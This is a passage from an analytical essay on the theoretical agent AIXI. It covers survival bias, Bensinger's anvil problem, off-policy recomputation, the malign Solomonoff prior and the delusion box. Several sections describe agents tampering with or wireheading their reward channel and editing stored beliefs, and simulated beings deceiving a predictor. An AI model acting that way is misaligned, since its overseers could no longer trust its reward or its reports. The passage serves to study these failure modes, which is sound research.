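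Making the agent explore more would not help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are sure to behave optimally in the long run in any environment. Such agents must keep trying everything, and each ends up either destroyed or in a position where it can no longer destroy itself. A designer who wants an agent to know about dangers such as cliffs has to supply that knowledge in some other way.

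### Is the belief a mistake?

In the risky world, every survivor is wrong about the danger, but its reasoning may still be sound. Suppose 1,000 agents start in the safe world and 1,000 in the world with a 10 per cent risk of death per step, and none knows which world it is in.

| Steps survived | Survivors in the safe world | Survivors in the risky world | Risk each survivor predicts | Expected deaths at the next step |
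|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 100 of 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 349 | 2.6% | 35 of 1,349 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 122 | 1.1% | 12 of 1,122 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.5 of 1,005 |

After 20 steps, about 12 of the 1,122 survivors will die at the next step, which matches the 1.1 per cent they predict. This prediction is too low for the 122 agents in the risky world and slightly too high for the 1,000 in the safe one. But no agent can tell which group it belongs to, and the prediction is right for the two groups together. An agent that did not update on its own survival would still predict 5 per cent, more than four times the actual rate.

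Martin and colleagues attribute AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive to an observation selection effect, because AIXI only experiences histories in which it is alive. Philosophers disagree about whether such an effect makes the evidence unreliable. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that the historical record gives us no reason for confidence about the probability of events that would certainly have wiped out humanity, because nobody would have been left to find one in the record.

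In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that survival is good evidence after all. He imagines a planet where each generation faces an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption. In the version closest to AIXI's situation, every eruption is fatal. Jack belongs to a late generation and knows that there has never been an eruption. Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that eruptions are rare, just as he would be confident that a coin seldom lands heads after seeing it land tails 1,000 times in a row.

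The opposing intuition comes from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If you catch only long fish, you learn nothing about the short ones, because the net could not have held them. Thomas replies that the holes would normally be the same size however many short fish there were, so their size is not evidence either. But Jack would be very unlikely to be alive so many generations later if eruptions were common.

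To test this, Thomas adds Jill, who has been learning about Earth from her home on Mars. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she could have found Earth destroyed and can treat its survival as ordinary evidence. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect the estimate. He expects some resistance to one step of the argument, because the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and on some views about how to reason from one's own existence, this changes how Jill should treat the chances.

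An engineer in the next room could take Jill's role as AIXI's observer. If she began with the same even odds and watched the machine survive 20 steps, she too would assign the risky world a probability of 10.8 per cent. Unlike people who study only survivors, the machine did not choose its case on the basis of survival. Thomas's argument seems right here, and the table supports it.

However, the table depends on the starting odds. Suppose that nine worlds in ten are risky, so that 200 agents start in the safe world and 1,800 in the risky one, but each agent still begins by giving the two worlds even odds. After 20 steps, 200 agents survive in the safe world and about 219 in the risky one. The survivors predict a 1.1 per cent risk of dying at the next step, but 5.2 per cent of them die. AIXI gets its starting odds from the lengths of programs. Nothing guarantees that these odds match how common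 dangerous worlds are, and surviving for longer cannot correct any mismatch.

An agent with a strong prior belief in the danger would take a long time to lose it. If the risky program were 13 bits shorter than its safe counterpart, it would start with odds of 8,192 to 1 in its favour, and the agent would need to survive 86 steps at 10 per cent risk before the odds were even. Only about one agent in 8,600 lasts that long. Few agents therefore survive long enough to be badly misled, but those that do are the only ones left to act on their beliefs.

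Suppose an agent has one step left and receives a reward of 1 if it survives. Using a shield against all danger reduces that reward by 0.03. A new agent estimates the risk of dying at 5 per cent and uses the shield. An agent that has survived ten unprotected steps estimates the risk at 2.6 per cent and declines it. In the risky world, its expected reward is then 0.9 instead of 0.97. If it had been given a shield for those ten steps, it would have learned nothing from surviving them and would have used the shield for the last one. So in a risky world, agents exposed to danger are less careful than agents protected from it.

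### Missing probability as ignorance

All this assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of their 2025 work, Wyeth says he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified it. A program that stops producing output may have stopped making predictions without predicting the agent's death.

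On this view, a semimeasure is an incomplete forecast. If it gives 0.6 to a bright image and 0.3 to a dark one, the probability of a bright image could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, depending on where the remaining 0.1 belongs. The forecast therefore represents a set of probability distributions, which Wyeth and Hutter call a credal set. They study a pessimistic rule for choosing with such a set, under which the agent picks the policy whose worst case across the distributions is best. They formalize this rule with the Choquet integral.

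If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the change of interpretation does not affect the agent's behaviour. At worst, the unassigned 0.1 would lead to a reward of 0 in every later cycle, which is how the agent of Martin and colleagues values death. The two agents can behave differently when 0 is not a possible reward.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example called the "perilous" environment. The agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a one-half chance that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The first reward counts for half its amount, the next for a quarter, and so on.

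On the death reading, always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always choosing 2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3, because each further reward of 2 is discounted by another half and is half as likely to arrive. The agent therefore chooses 1, the safe action.

On the ignorance reading, the worst that could follow the silence is a reward of 1 in every cycle, because the environment has no lower reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that always choosing 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Its value is 4/3, which is more than the safe policy's 1, so the agent now chooses 2. A third option is to rescale the probabilities, which ignores the silence.

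| Treatment of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 per cycle | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Rescaled away | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If we assign each cycle after the silence a value of $d$, always choosing 2 is worth $(2+2d)/3$, which exceeds 1 when $d > 1/2$. The agent's choice therefore depends on $d$, which the environment does not specify.

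The pessimistic rule also stops the agent's choice from changing when a constant is added to the rewards. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the perilous environment means that choosing 1 pays −1 and choosing 2 pays 0. On the death reading, always choosing 1 is now worth −1 and always choosing 2 is worth 0, so the agent switches from 1 to 2. On the ignorance reading, the value of always choosing 1 falls from 1 to −1 and the value of always choosing 2 falls from 4/3 to −2/3, so the agent chooses 2 both before and after. Every possible future goes on forever on this reading, so the subtraction lowers all of them by the same amount. Shifting the reward scale would therefore not make such an agent suicidal, but engineers also could not use negative rewards to make it seek silence.

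This reading also makes the growing confidence of survivors seem less strange. The odds shift towards the safe twin exactly as before, but the agent learns only that a program which assigns all of its probability predicts better than one which leaves some unassigned, and this is not evidence about whether the agent is in danger.

Wyeth and Hutter developed these ideas as part of a larger project to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. A designer must then decide how to value histories that stop. On the death reading, the designer has to give them utilities too and can choose any number, so an early end might count as a disaster, a relief, or no worse than what came before it. The pessimistic rule leaves the designer less freedom, because it values a history that stops by its worst possible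 continuation. It cannot represent an agent that would rather stop than carry on badly, as the suicidal agent would.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button in cycle $t$. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and in cycle 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the total.

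The pessimistic rule also has a computational advantage. If utilities are never negative, and a computer can approximate both them and the environment's probabilities from below, then it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This can fail when the utilities of histories that stop are chosen freely. But being easier to approximate does not make a rule a better guide to action, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify expecting the worst. They suggest that there might instead be a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

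Interpreting missing probability as death has another weakness, which rescaling would not fix. A program can model the destruction of AIXI's chip in full detail and still print black images with a reward of 0 afterward. No probability is missing from this program's predictions, so the agent has not died by Martin and colleagues' definition, even though its body is gone. The anvil problem starts with programs like this one.

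## Does the agent expect to survive the destruction of its body?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of AIXI, named this worry the anvil problem, and Bensinger illustrates it with a story. Engineers find a portal to a universe with unlimited computing power and use it to run AIXI. They reward it for scientific exploration, and it soon outdoes every human scientist. When they let it design its own experiments, it drops an anvil on its head to see what happens.

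The story contains three claims:

- AIXI cannot represent its own end.
- AIXI expects percepts to keep coming by some other route once its hardware is gone.
- AIXI will therefore destroy its hardware.

These claims need separate arguments because an agent that can't imagine its own end could still take good care of its computer, and one that understands death perfectly could destroy itself by accident.

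### Can AIXI represent its own end?

Bensinger originally wrote that a standard Solomonoff predictor has no hypotheses in which its data stop. Taken literally, this is wrong for AIXI as researchers now define it, since its hypotheses include programs that stop producing output. Wyeth made this point years later in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, and added that in some cases the most plausible hypothesis could be that the data stop. Bensinger's complaint fits Hutter's older formula for an unending future better, because that formula excludes every history that stops.

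An anonymous AIXI specialist who responded to Bensinger thought that the distinction hardly mattered. AIXI considers programs that print "black" forever together with the lowest possible reward. To an agent that cares only about reward, such a future is no better than one with no further input. A commenter who posted as V_V pointed out that a program can also keep the modelled world running but ignore everything the agent does after a certain action. The agent would then have lost its body in every sense that affects its rewards.

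Bensinger replied that a program that stops is closer to a prediction that everything ends, and doesn't describe a world that carries on without AIXI. A statistician who posted as Cyan answered that AIXI's predictions are about its input tape, but the programs behind them can model whole universes, including ones in which the agent no longer exists.

Cyan seems to be right. AIXI can represent a future in which its robot has been destroyed and no more reward arrives, though not one in which the computer choosing its actions has stopped, because its formula keeps choosing actions in every future it considers. But a future without reward is enough to deter AIXI if it finds that future likely.

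### What would AIXI expect to see after the anvil lands?

In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI asks what the agent would expect to experience just after an anvil hits it. Bensinger replies that it depends on what the agent has experienced before. If it has always been in a lab, it will probably expect to go on seeing the lab. If grit has sometimes blurred its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. If it has learned about its hardware, it might in effect treat itself as an immortal lump trapped inside, able to fly or lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone.

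He bases this on program length. If any program explains the agent's past and then predicts a complete break, deleting the break gives a shorter program that explains the past equally well, so the agent will favour it. As an analogy, Bensinger imagines a morning when you keep getting burned and cut in strange ways while trying to use a toaster. You might well expect another injury, but you would hardly conclude that the universe will cease to exist if you try again.

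The argument works if predicting a break takes an extra instruction, but some programs predict one without it. Suppose AIXI has a good model of its lab. Two programs could turn that model into camera images. "Cable" prints the signal that the modeled camera sends down its cable, and "Viewpoint" prints the scene as it would look from the camera's position. The two agree as long as the camera works. After the anvil lands, Cable prints only zeros because a crushed camera sends no signal, while Viewpoint continues to show the lab, including the wrecked robot.

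Neither program contains a rule about death. Cable predicts the blackout from the same physics it uses to predict everything else, so it needs no extra bits for the blackout. It is hard to know in advance which program is shorter, but experience can distinguish between them. If a technician unplugs the camera for a minute, Cable predicts the black images correctly. Viewpoint needs an extra rule that covers unplugged cameras but not crushed ones.

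Cyan made a similar argument in the comments, that programs predicting ordinary physics everywhere except in the agent's own hardware are longer because they have to single out that hardware. Another reader, itaibn0, objected that every program AIXI considers must single out the hardware, since the agent's inputs come from there. Cyan replied that the agent can learn where its inputs come from without treating its hardware as exempt from ordinary physics.

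The reward also travels along a cable. If a dead cable reads as 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, Cable predicts the worst possible reward forever. But if the engineers had used a string of zeros to encode the best reward, the same correct physics would make the anvil attractive to the agent.

Bensinger also doubted that AIXI could learn from what happens to other machines. People who see others die draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves, but AIXI does not regard itself as a member of any such class. A commenter posting as cromulented applied this to twin AIXIs. If one watches an anvil crush the other, its own inputs continue, so the other's destruction is just another percept to it.

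In reply, a reader called matheist proposed a harder case. Several AIXItls are in a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can plug into the others' records of observations and rewards. An anvil falls on one of them, and when the others plug into its records, they read garbage. The shortest explanation of all their records may be that all these machines work in the same way, including the one whose inputs are being predicted. The survivors would then have reason to avoid anvils.

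Neither AIXI nor AIXItl can contain a full model of its twin, but a program can predict that a crushed machine sends no usable signal by modelling the anvil and the cable, without working out what the machine was calculating. AIXI observes the twin's destruction only through percepts, which is also how it learns about gravity.

This shows that program length does not automatically favour the prediction of survival, though it does not prove that Cable-like programs would win. Bensinger acknowledged in a comment that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

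### Why expecting to survive is not a reason to drop the anvil

An agent that expects to survive dropping an anvil on itself still needs a reason to do it. AIXI has no intrinsic curiosity, so it experiments only when it expects the results to increase its reward.

Suppose 1,000 cycles remain and AIXI expects 0.5 per cycle if it carries on as before, for a total of 500. It also gives a 1 per cent probability to the idea that the anvil would free it to earn 0.9 per cycle. Whether it drops the anvil depends on what it expects in the other 99 per cent of cases:

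| Belief about the other 99 per cent | Value of dropping the anvil | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stay at 0.5 per cycle | 9 + 495 = 504 | Drop it |
| 98 per cent stay at 0.5, and 1 per cent fall to 0 for good | 9 + 490 = 499 | Leave it |

If the agent is sure that the anvil can do no harm, it has nothing to lose by dropping it and might gain. If it assigns a 1 per cent chance to lasting harm, it will not drop the anvil. It stands to gain 400 or lose 500, so it drops the anvil only if it thinks the chance of a gain is more than 1.25 times the chance of ruin. The danger therefore depends on the ratio between two small probabilities, and Bensinger does not estimate either one.

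The agent might also protect its computer without identifying with it. A commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could test the connection by making a trivial change to BRAIN, and would then know that its actions affect the world only through this machine. Bensinger agreed the scenario was reasonable, but expected AIXI to treat BRAIN like a shovel or any other tool. He thought people take more care with an object they believe to be themselves. Dankane replied that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its inputs if BRAIN broke, which seemed reason enough for caution.

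This works for damage that the agent can foresee. If AIXI believed that BRAIN was its only means of acting on the world, it would have reason to protect BRAIN. It would have less reason if it believed that its choices might affect the world by some other route after BRAIN was destroyed. Bensinger raised this possibility with his example of lifting objects by telepathy.

### Can a special symbol for death help?

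Xia proposes letting the programs print a third symbol, 2, which would mean DEATH. The designers would delete every program that prints anything else after a . Alternatively, they could allow programs to halt. Either change would give the agent a hypothesis that represents death as the designers intend.

A program that predicts DEATH would get very little weight. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits explains everything AIXI has seen. A second program is the same, except that it prints DEATH from then on if the anvil lands. If this added rule takes 15 bits, the second program starts with $2^{-15}$, or 1/32,768, of the weight of the first. If these are the only two programs that matter, AIXI gives DEATH a probability of about 1 in 32,768.

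Surviving can't make the DEATH program more likely, because both programs make the same predictions until the anvil falls. AIXI likewise learned nothing about the cliff it never jumped from. A program that predicts DEATH on a fixed date does even worse, because surviving past that date rules it out. Only the anvil's fall could provide evidence for the DEATH program, and by then the agent would have no decisions left to make.

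With the rewards in the earlier example, a DEATH probability of 1 in 32,768 would stop the agent only if it assigned a probability below about 1 in 26,000 to gaining from the anvil.

The figure of 15 bits is illustrative, since it depends on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. On a machine with a short built-in code for DEATH, the same rule might take 3 bits and start with a probability of 1 in 8. A constant number of extra errors does little harm to a predictor that can carry on after its mistakes, but even one may destroy an agent under an anvil.

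Xia also argues that after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor will give a high probability to 2 followed by endless zeros, although it has never seen a zero in the sequence. Bensinger concedes this in *The Problem with AIXI*, but argues that a real agent's past will not resemble a countdown, because every run of zeros it remembers eventually gave way to a 1, and every punishment eventually ended. Such an agent, he says, would have no more reason to predict DEATH than to expect the word "pineapple" after seeing nothing but numbers.

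An agent with several bodies might have more useful experience to learn from. Itaibn0 imagined one AIXI running on linked machines in different places. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent stops seeing and acting there. If each of ten machines earns 1 unit of reward per cycle, the total might fall from 10 to 9, 8, 7 and 6 as four are lost. The agent could then reasonably expect no reward once all ten were gone. A reader objected that losing sight of a city does not in itself give the agent a reason to care. Itaibn0 answered that if losing machines did not reduce the agent's rewards, even an agent that understood its situation perfectly would have no reason to protect them.

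Xia also suggests deleting every program in which good rewards continue after the signs of imminent death. To do this, the programmers would need to list every sequence of camera images that an agent might see just before it dies. Nobody could write that list, whereas the Cable program derives the consequences of a crushed camera from its model of the world.

### Can engineers teach AIXI to protect itself?

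Engineers could teach the agent better instead of changing its hypotheses. Xia's first idea is to attach a scanner that reports the state of each transistor in the agent's memory, while cameras show the agent its surroundings. AIXI would learn how its body fits into the room and how patterns in the chip correlate with what the robot does.

*The Problem with AIXI* accepts that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner perfectly. But the formula assumes that the agent will choose every later action based on everything it has observed by then, and no scanner reading can change this assumption. AIXI would know what its memory cells look like but would not conclude that damage to them could make it forget.

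Xia then proposes graded punishment. When AIXI starts to lift the anvil above its head, a supervisor reduces its reward a little, then further as the anvil rises. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so after eight such lessons it should recognise a ninth danger without help. It wouldn't need to understand death, just as a child can stay away from a socket without understanding electricity. Engineers could also connect damage sensors directly to the reward, which would work somewhat like pain.

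Bensinger has several objections. Some dangers give no warning before it is too late. Punishing AIXI for going near a cliff is fine if its job is to cure cancer, but not if its job is to rescue climbers. AIXI would also be learning what its supervisors consider deadly, so if it met a danger they had overlooked, it would correctly predict that nobody would punish it and go ahead.

Small punishments on the way down may also fail to deter AIXI if it suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. Bensinger estimates that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn. For an agent with 1,000 cycles left and a maximum reward of 1 per cycle, that would be about 1,000 units. The supervisors would have to teach the agent to expect a punishment that large through a series of much smaller ones, and fear of it might then dominate the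 agent's behavior.

The expected punishment would also be a false prediction about the cliff, and AIXI is good at detecting false predictions. It would notice that a hand moves towards a button just before each punishment. If the supervisor left the room, the agent could approach the edge and find that it was not punished.

Xia suggests raising AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it would expect to return there if its body were destroyed. Bensinger replies that a fear strong enough to prevent all testing might spread to harmless activities, while the agent's experiments would dispel a weaker one.

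These objections show that punishment is unreliable, but it could still be useful. The commenter Peterdjones argued that the risk need not be zero, because an AIXI foolish enough to destroy itself only wastes money. Bensinger answered that an agent that depends on its programmers to point out each danger will not be much better than they are at handling new ones. The specialist who had defended AIXI thought that supervisors could keep control with strong punishments and some deception, much as adults teach children, but admitted that this might become very hard over long periods.

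### Is this just the risk of learning by trial and error?

V_V thought Bensinger's diagnosis was wrong, because any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself if some mistakes are irreversible, whether or not it can represent itself. Cyan likewise remarked that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without constant supervision, though nobody attributes that to a Cartesian theory.

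In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter prove that an agent guaranteed to act optimally in the long run must keep trying everything. The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Suppose that such an agent tries a risky action ten times and then never again. In some computable environment, everything so far would have been the same, but an eleventh try would lead to heaven. The agent would not be optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent can never stop. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1 per cent.

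This argument does not depend on what the agent believes itself to be. An agent with a perfect understanding of embodiment would face the same choice between exploring everything and staying intact. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

AIXI has no such guarantee, and may stop exploring. Cohen and his co-authors give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing before some unknown time, and 1 from then on. AIXI initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to this time never coming and 25 per cent to it having already come. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. On a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, trying the other action once at the start is worth 0.5875,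 so AIXI should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action ever giving a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so AIXI stops trying.

The specialist considered this lack of a guarantee helpful for anyone who has to control the agent. AIXI explores only as much as it expects to be worthwhile, so it has no general urge to drop an anvil on itself, although it may still do so if it expects to lose little reward by trying.

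Bensinger answered V_V that no living person has experienced death, yet people predict and avoid it by generalising from others. In a reply to Peterdjones, he said agents can go wrong because they have too little data or because they start with bad assumptions. AIXI is supposed to be an ideal that fails only for lack of data, but Bensinger claims its assumptions are bad as well.

The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose AIXI had watched anvils crush thousands of computers, with full access to the signals from each, and had also found its own computer and the cables that connect it to the robot. If it still expected to survive an anvil strike unharmed, lack of data would not be a good explanation. Nobody has proved what it would expect. The comparison between Cable and Viewpoint gives some reason to think that it would expect not to survive, and if so, V_V's diagnosis explains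 most of the original story. The remaining problem is how an agent can survive until it has such evidence.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a different kind of teacher for that period. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the next action, more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. This partly answers Bensinger's point about dangers that supervisors overlook. A mentor may avoid a deadly sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if he would not have recognised the danger. However, the mentor must not cause disasters himself.

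### Can AIXI learn about its body by watching itself act?

Hutter believes that the anvil problem won't matter in practice. Wyeth, who discussed it with him, summarised his view in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. Just as you see your hand and the words it writes on paper, AIXI would see through its camera what its actions do. From this it could build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

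That exception covers the chip, which is what the anvil would crush. The specialist argued that AIXI could handle even some changes to the chip. Suppose that after cycle 718, the action that used to stretch out the robot's left arm stretches out the right one instead. AIXI will still believe it chose the original action, but it will see the right arm move and can learn that the environment now responds differently. AIXI's hypotheses include the changed world as long as a program can describe the change.

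Another specialist found the discussion philosophically interesting but saw no sign that AIXI would run into trouble before it was far more intelligent than a human. This reply seems hasty, since an anvil is dangerous to a machine of any intelligence. The argument about the arms is more useful, but it works only if AIXI still remembers choosing the original action. If the disturbance also changes AIXI's record of its action, AIXI has no mismatch to notice.

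### How off-policy AIXI recomputes its past

Wyeth and Hutter eventually traced their disagreement to this gap. They had been using slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

AIXI is defined as the policy that is best from the beginning, which determines its behaviour only after histories that it could have produced itself. After other histories, which researchers call "off-policy", the policy need not follow the formula for the best action, as Wyeth and Hutter mention in a footnote. An electrode in the agent's hardware could produce an off-policy history by making the agent press the wrong button.

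The natural extension is to plan from the history that actually happened. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. You have seen which buttons he pressed and what happened on the screen, but you learn nothing about the rules of the game from the fact that he chose badly. In the same way, AIXI would not learn that the electrode caused its bad actions, and might later fail to see that an anvil is dangerous.

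Wyeth proposed an alternative in which the agent ignores the recorded actions and works out what it would have done. Let $\pi$ be the ordinary AIXI policy, with ties between actions broken by a fixed rule. The recomputed actions are

$$a^*_t := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

and off-policy AIXI chooses its next action as if they had been its real ones:

$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}) := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

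For example, suppose AIXI would have pressed the left button, but an electrode made it press the right one, and a bell rang. The natural extension learns that the right button rings the bell. Off-policy AIXI reconstructs its choice as "left" and learns that choosing left can ring the bell. If it also saw its hand go to the right, it has evidence that something kept its hand from following its choice.

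Wyeth calls this interference action corruption, and describes it with a rule $f$ that gives the probability of each actual action $a'$ when the agent has chosen $a$. The rule may also depend on what has happened before. Any environment $\mu$ can be combined with the rule to form a new environment, $\mu_f$, in which the interference is part of the world:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

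Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts up to cycle $t$, and the double bar means "given these actions". The formula considers every sequence of actions that might actually have come out, and weights each by its probability under $f$. Wyeth's theorem is then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t},\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that off-policy AIXI, with its actions corrupted, receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in the original world. The right side is the probability that an undisturbed AIXI receives them in a world that corrupts its actions from outside. If an electrode turns "left" into "right" one time in ten, and only the right button rings the bell, both agents hear the bell with probability 0.1 when they choose left.

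The proof starts from the fact that off-policy AIXI's intended action depends only on its percepts, so that action is always $a^*_i$, whatever the electrode did earlier. Substituting $a^*$ into the formula for $\mu_f$ gives the right side. The two agents therefore also have the same expected reward. AIXI can already learn about worlds like $\mu_f$ if $f$ is computable, so off-policy AIXI can treat a disturbance in its own hardware as another fact about the world.

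The argument that extends this to the anvil is informal. Suppose that before engineers give AIXI powerful actuators, they let it learn physics, and they interfere with its chip in ways that do no lasting damage. A weak magnet disrupts 2 per cent of its actions, a stronger one disrupts 10 per cent, and briefly cutting the power disrupts them all. The agent can see its own movements, so it notices when they don't match the actions it chose. The shortest explanation is that its choices reach the world through the chip, which obeys ordinary physics. The same physics implies that dropping an anvil on the chip would disrupt every later action permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 for ever. The agent then has a strong reason to avoid this, although it still cannot believe that the chip makes its choices.

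Wyeth also considered whether this agent might conclude that its choices have no effect, as in Christiano's Model 2. When the hardware works properly, he expects the agent to conclude that its choices matter, because that hypothesis predicts better. The agent's own recomputation gives the right action every time, whereas predicting the chip's output from physics is very difficult.

The proposal has several limits, most of which Wyeth points out himself. A real machine would only approximate the best actions. As it improved, it might mistake its earlier, worse choices for corruption. It might then seek more computing power to reduce this "corruption", but Wyeth could not prove that it would. The agent learns about its embodiment only from disturbances that affect its performance, so seeing other computers might teach it nothing about itself. It also has to recompute all its earlier decisions,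 about 1,000 of them at cycle 1,000.

The theorem also assumes that only the agent's outputs go wrong, while its percepts and calculations stay intact. A blow that scrambled the agent's memory would break the equivalence, because it would change the percepts from which the agent reconstructs its actions. So the result covers an electrode that moves the robot's arm, but not one that erases the record of the experiment. Still, Wyeth's proposal handles the original story better than punishment does, because the agent learns a true fact about anvils and has no reason to stop believing it when its supervisors leave.

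### Could simulators control what the agent sees next?

Wyeth's change doesn't alter how AIXI weights programs, and that weighting may favour some strange explanations of where the next percept comes from. The online essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument from a post by Paul Christiano. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using Solomonoff induction, they could simulate that person's world and make their own universe output accurate predictions of it. Once the program simulating their universe had gained enough weight, they could change its output at an important moment to influence a decision.

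The essay estimates that such a universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the data leading up to an important decision might contain a million bytes. For AIXI, such a program would be another way percepts could continue after the anvil falls. The beings could keep sending images and rewards, or promise them in advance to make the anvil attractive.

One reply resembles Bensinger's argument about programs that halt. A program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive should be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, so induction should favor the honest program. The essay answers that deception needs no extra instruction, because the program specifies only a universe, whose inhabitants decide when to deceive. Similarly, Cable needs no special rule to make the screen go black.

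This reply answers the objection about length, but it doesn't show that the simulators would have much influence. The byte counts are guesses, and the simulators would have to devote enormous resources to predicting a world other than their own. The argument also relies on Solomonoff induction ignoring how long a program runs. AIXItl gives each program only $t$ steps per cycle, so unless $t$ were astronomically large, it would cut off a simulated universe long before anyone had evolved in it.

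## Why would the agent take control of its own reward signal?

AIXI itself can control what it receives much more directly than someone simulating a universe could, because its reward arrives along a wire in the same world as its robot. Suppose engineers send a cleaning robot a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on how clean the room is, and good work brings about 0.6 per cycle. If the robot connects a battery to the wire so that it always reads 1, the robot receives 1 per cycle even when the room is filthy.

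AIXI's formula therefore gives the future with the battery a higher score. Bensinger called this preference solipsism. It affects any agent whose goal is defined on an input channel, because the agent can satisfy the goal by controlling the channel. In *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the essay that preceded *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger adds that knowledge makes this worse, because an agent that understands its surroundings better may find more ways to seize the channel.

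Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces or delivers the reward. In its extreme form, wireheading, the agent sets its own reward input directly. Tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a task or its test. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a simple example of reward hacking without tampering: a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles. The designers could write a better rule that gives no reward for circling, but its output would still have to reach the agent through some physical channel.

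AIXI cannot model its own computation, but this does not prevent it from tampering with the wire that carries its reward. The wire, the battery and the engineers are all outside that computation, so the programs AIXI uses to model its environment can describe them as well as they describe the furniture.

### Which part of the channel is worth altering?

A reward may pass through several stages on its way to the agent, and interfering with a stage pays only if it changes the final number. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, work out which stages matter under different designs:

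| How the reward arises | What the agent may gain by altering |
|---|---|
| The environment sends it directly | The reward signal |
| A program computes it from the state of the world | The signal or the program |
| A program computes it from the agent's observations | Also the observations, or the process that produces them |
| A program computes it from the agent's beliefs | Also the stored beliefs, or the code that updates them |

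In standard AIXI, the agent gains nothing by faking the camera image, because the reward stays the same. But if the machine computes the reward from the image, a fake image of a clean room earns as much reward as a real one. A robot that loses reward for seeing dirt can then avoid the loss by closing its eyes.

If the reward depends on what the robot believes, closing its eyes no longer helps, because a black image isn't evidence that the floor is clean. But the robot may be able to edit the belief if it is stored in memory. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs correctly would have a reason to edit them. In their small simulations, the agents tampered consistently once they could plan far enough ahead.

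### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau replaced all these stages with one hypothetical device, the delusion box, which can rewrite anything before it reaches the agent. The environment then has two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about and produces an output $o^e_t$ at each step. The box applies a function $d_t$ to this output, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

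Each of the agent's actions also has two parts: an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and a program for the box to run. At first the box runs a program that changes nothing. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign some probability $P$ to the box existing.

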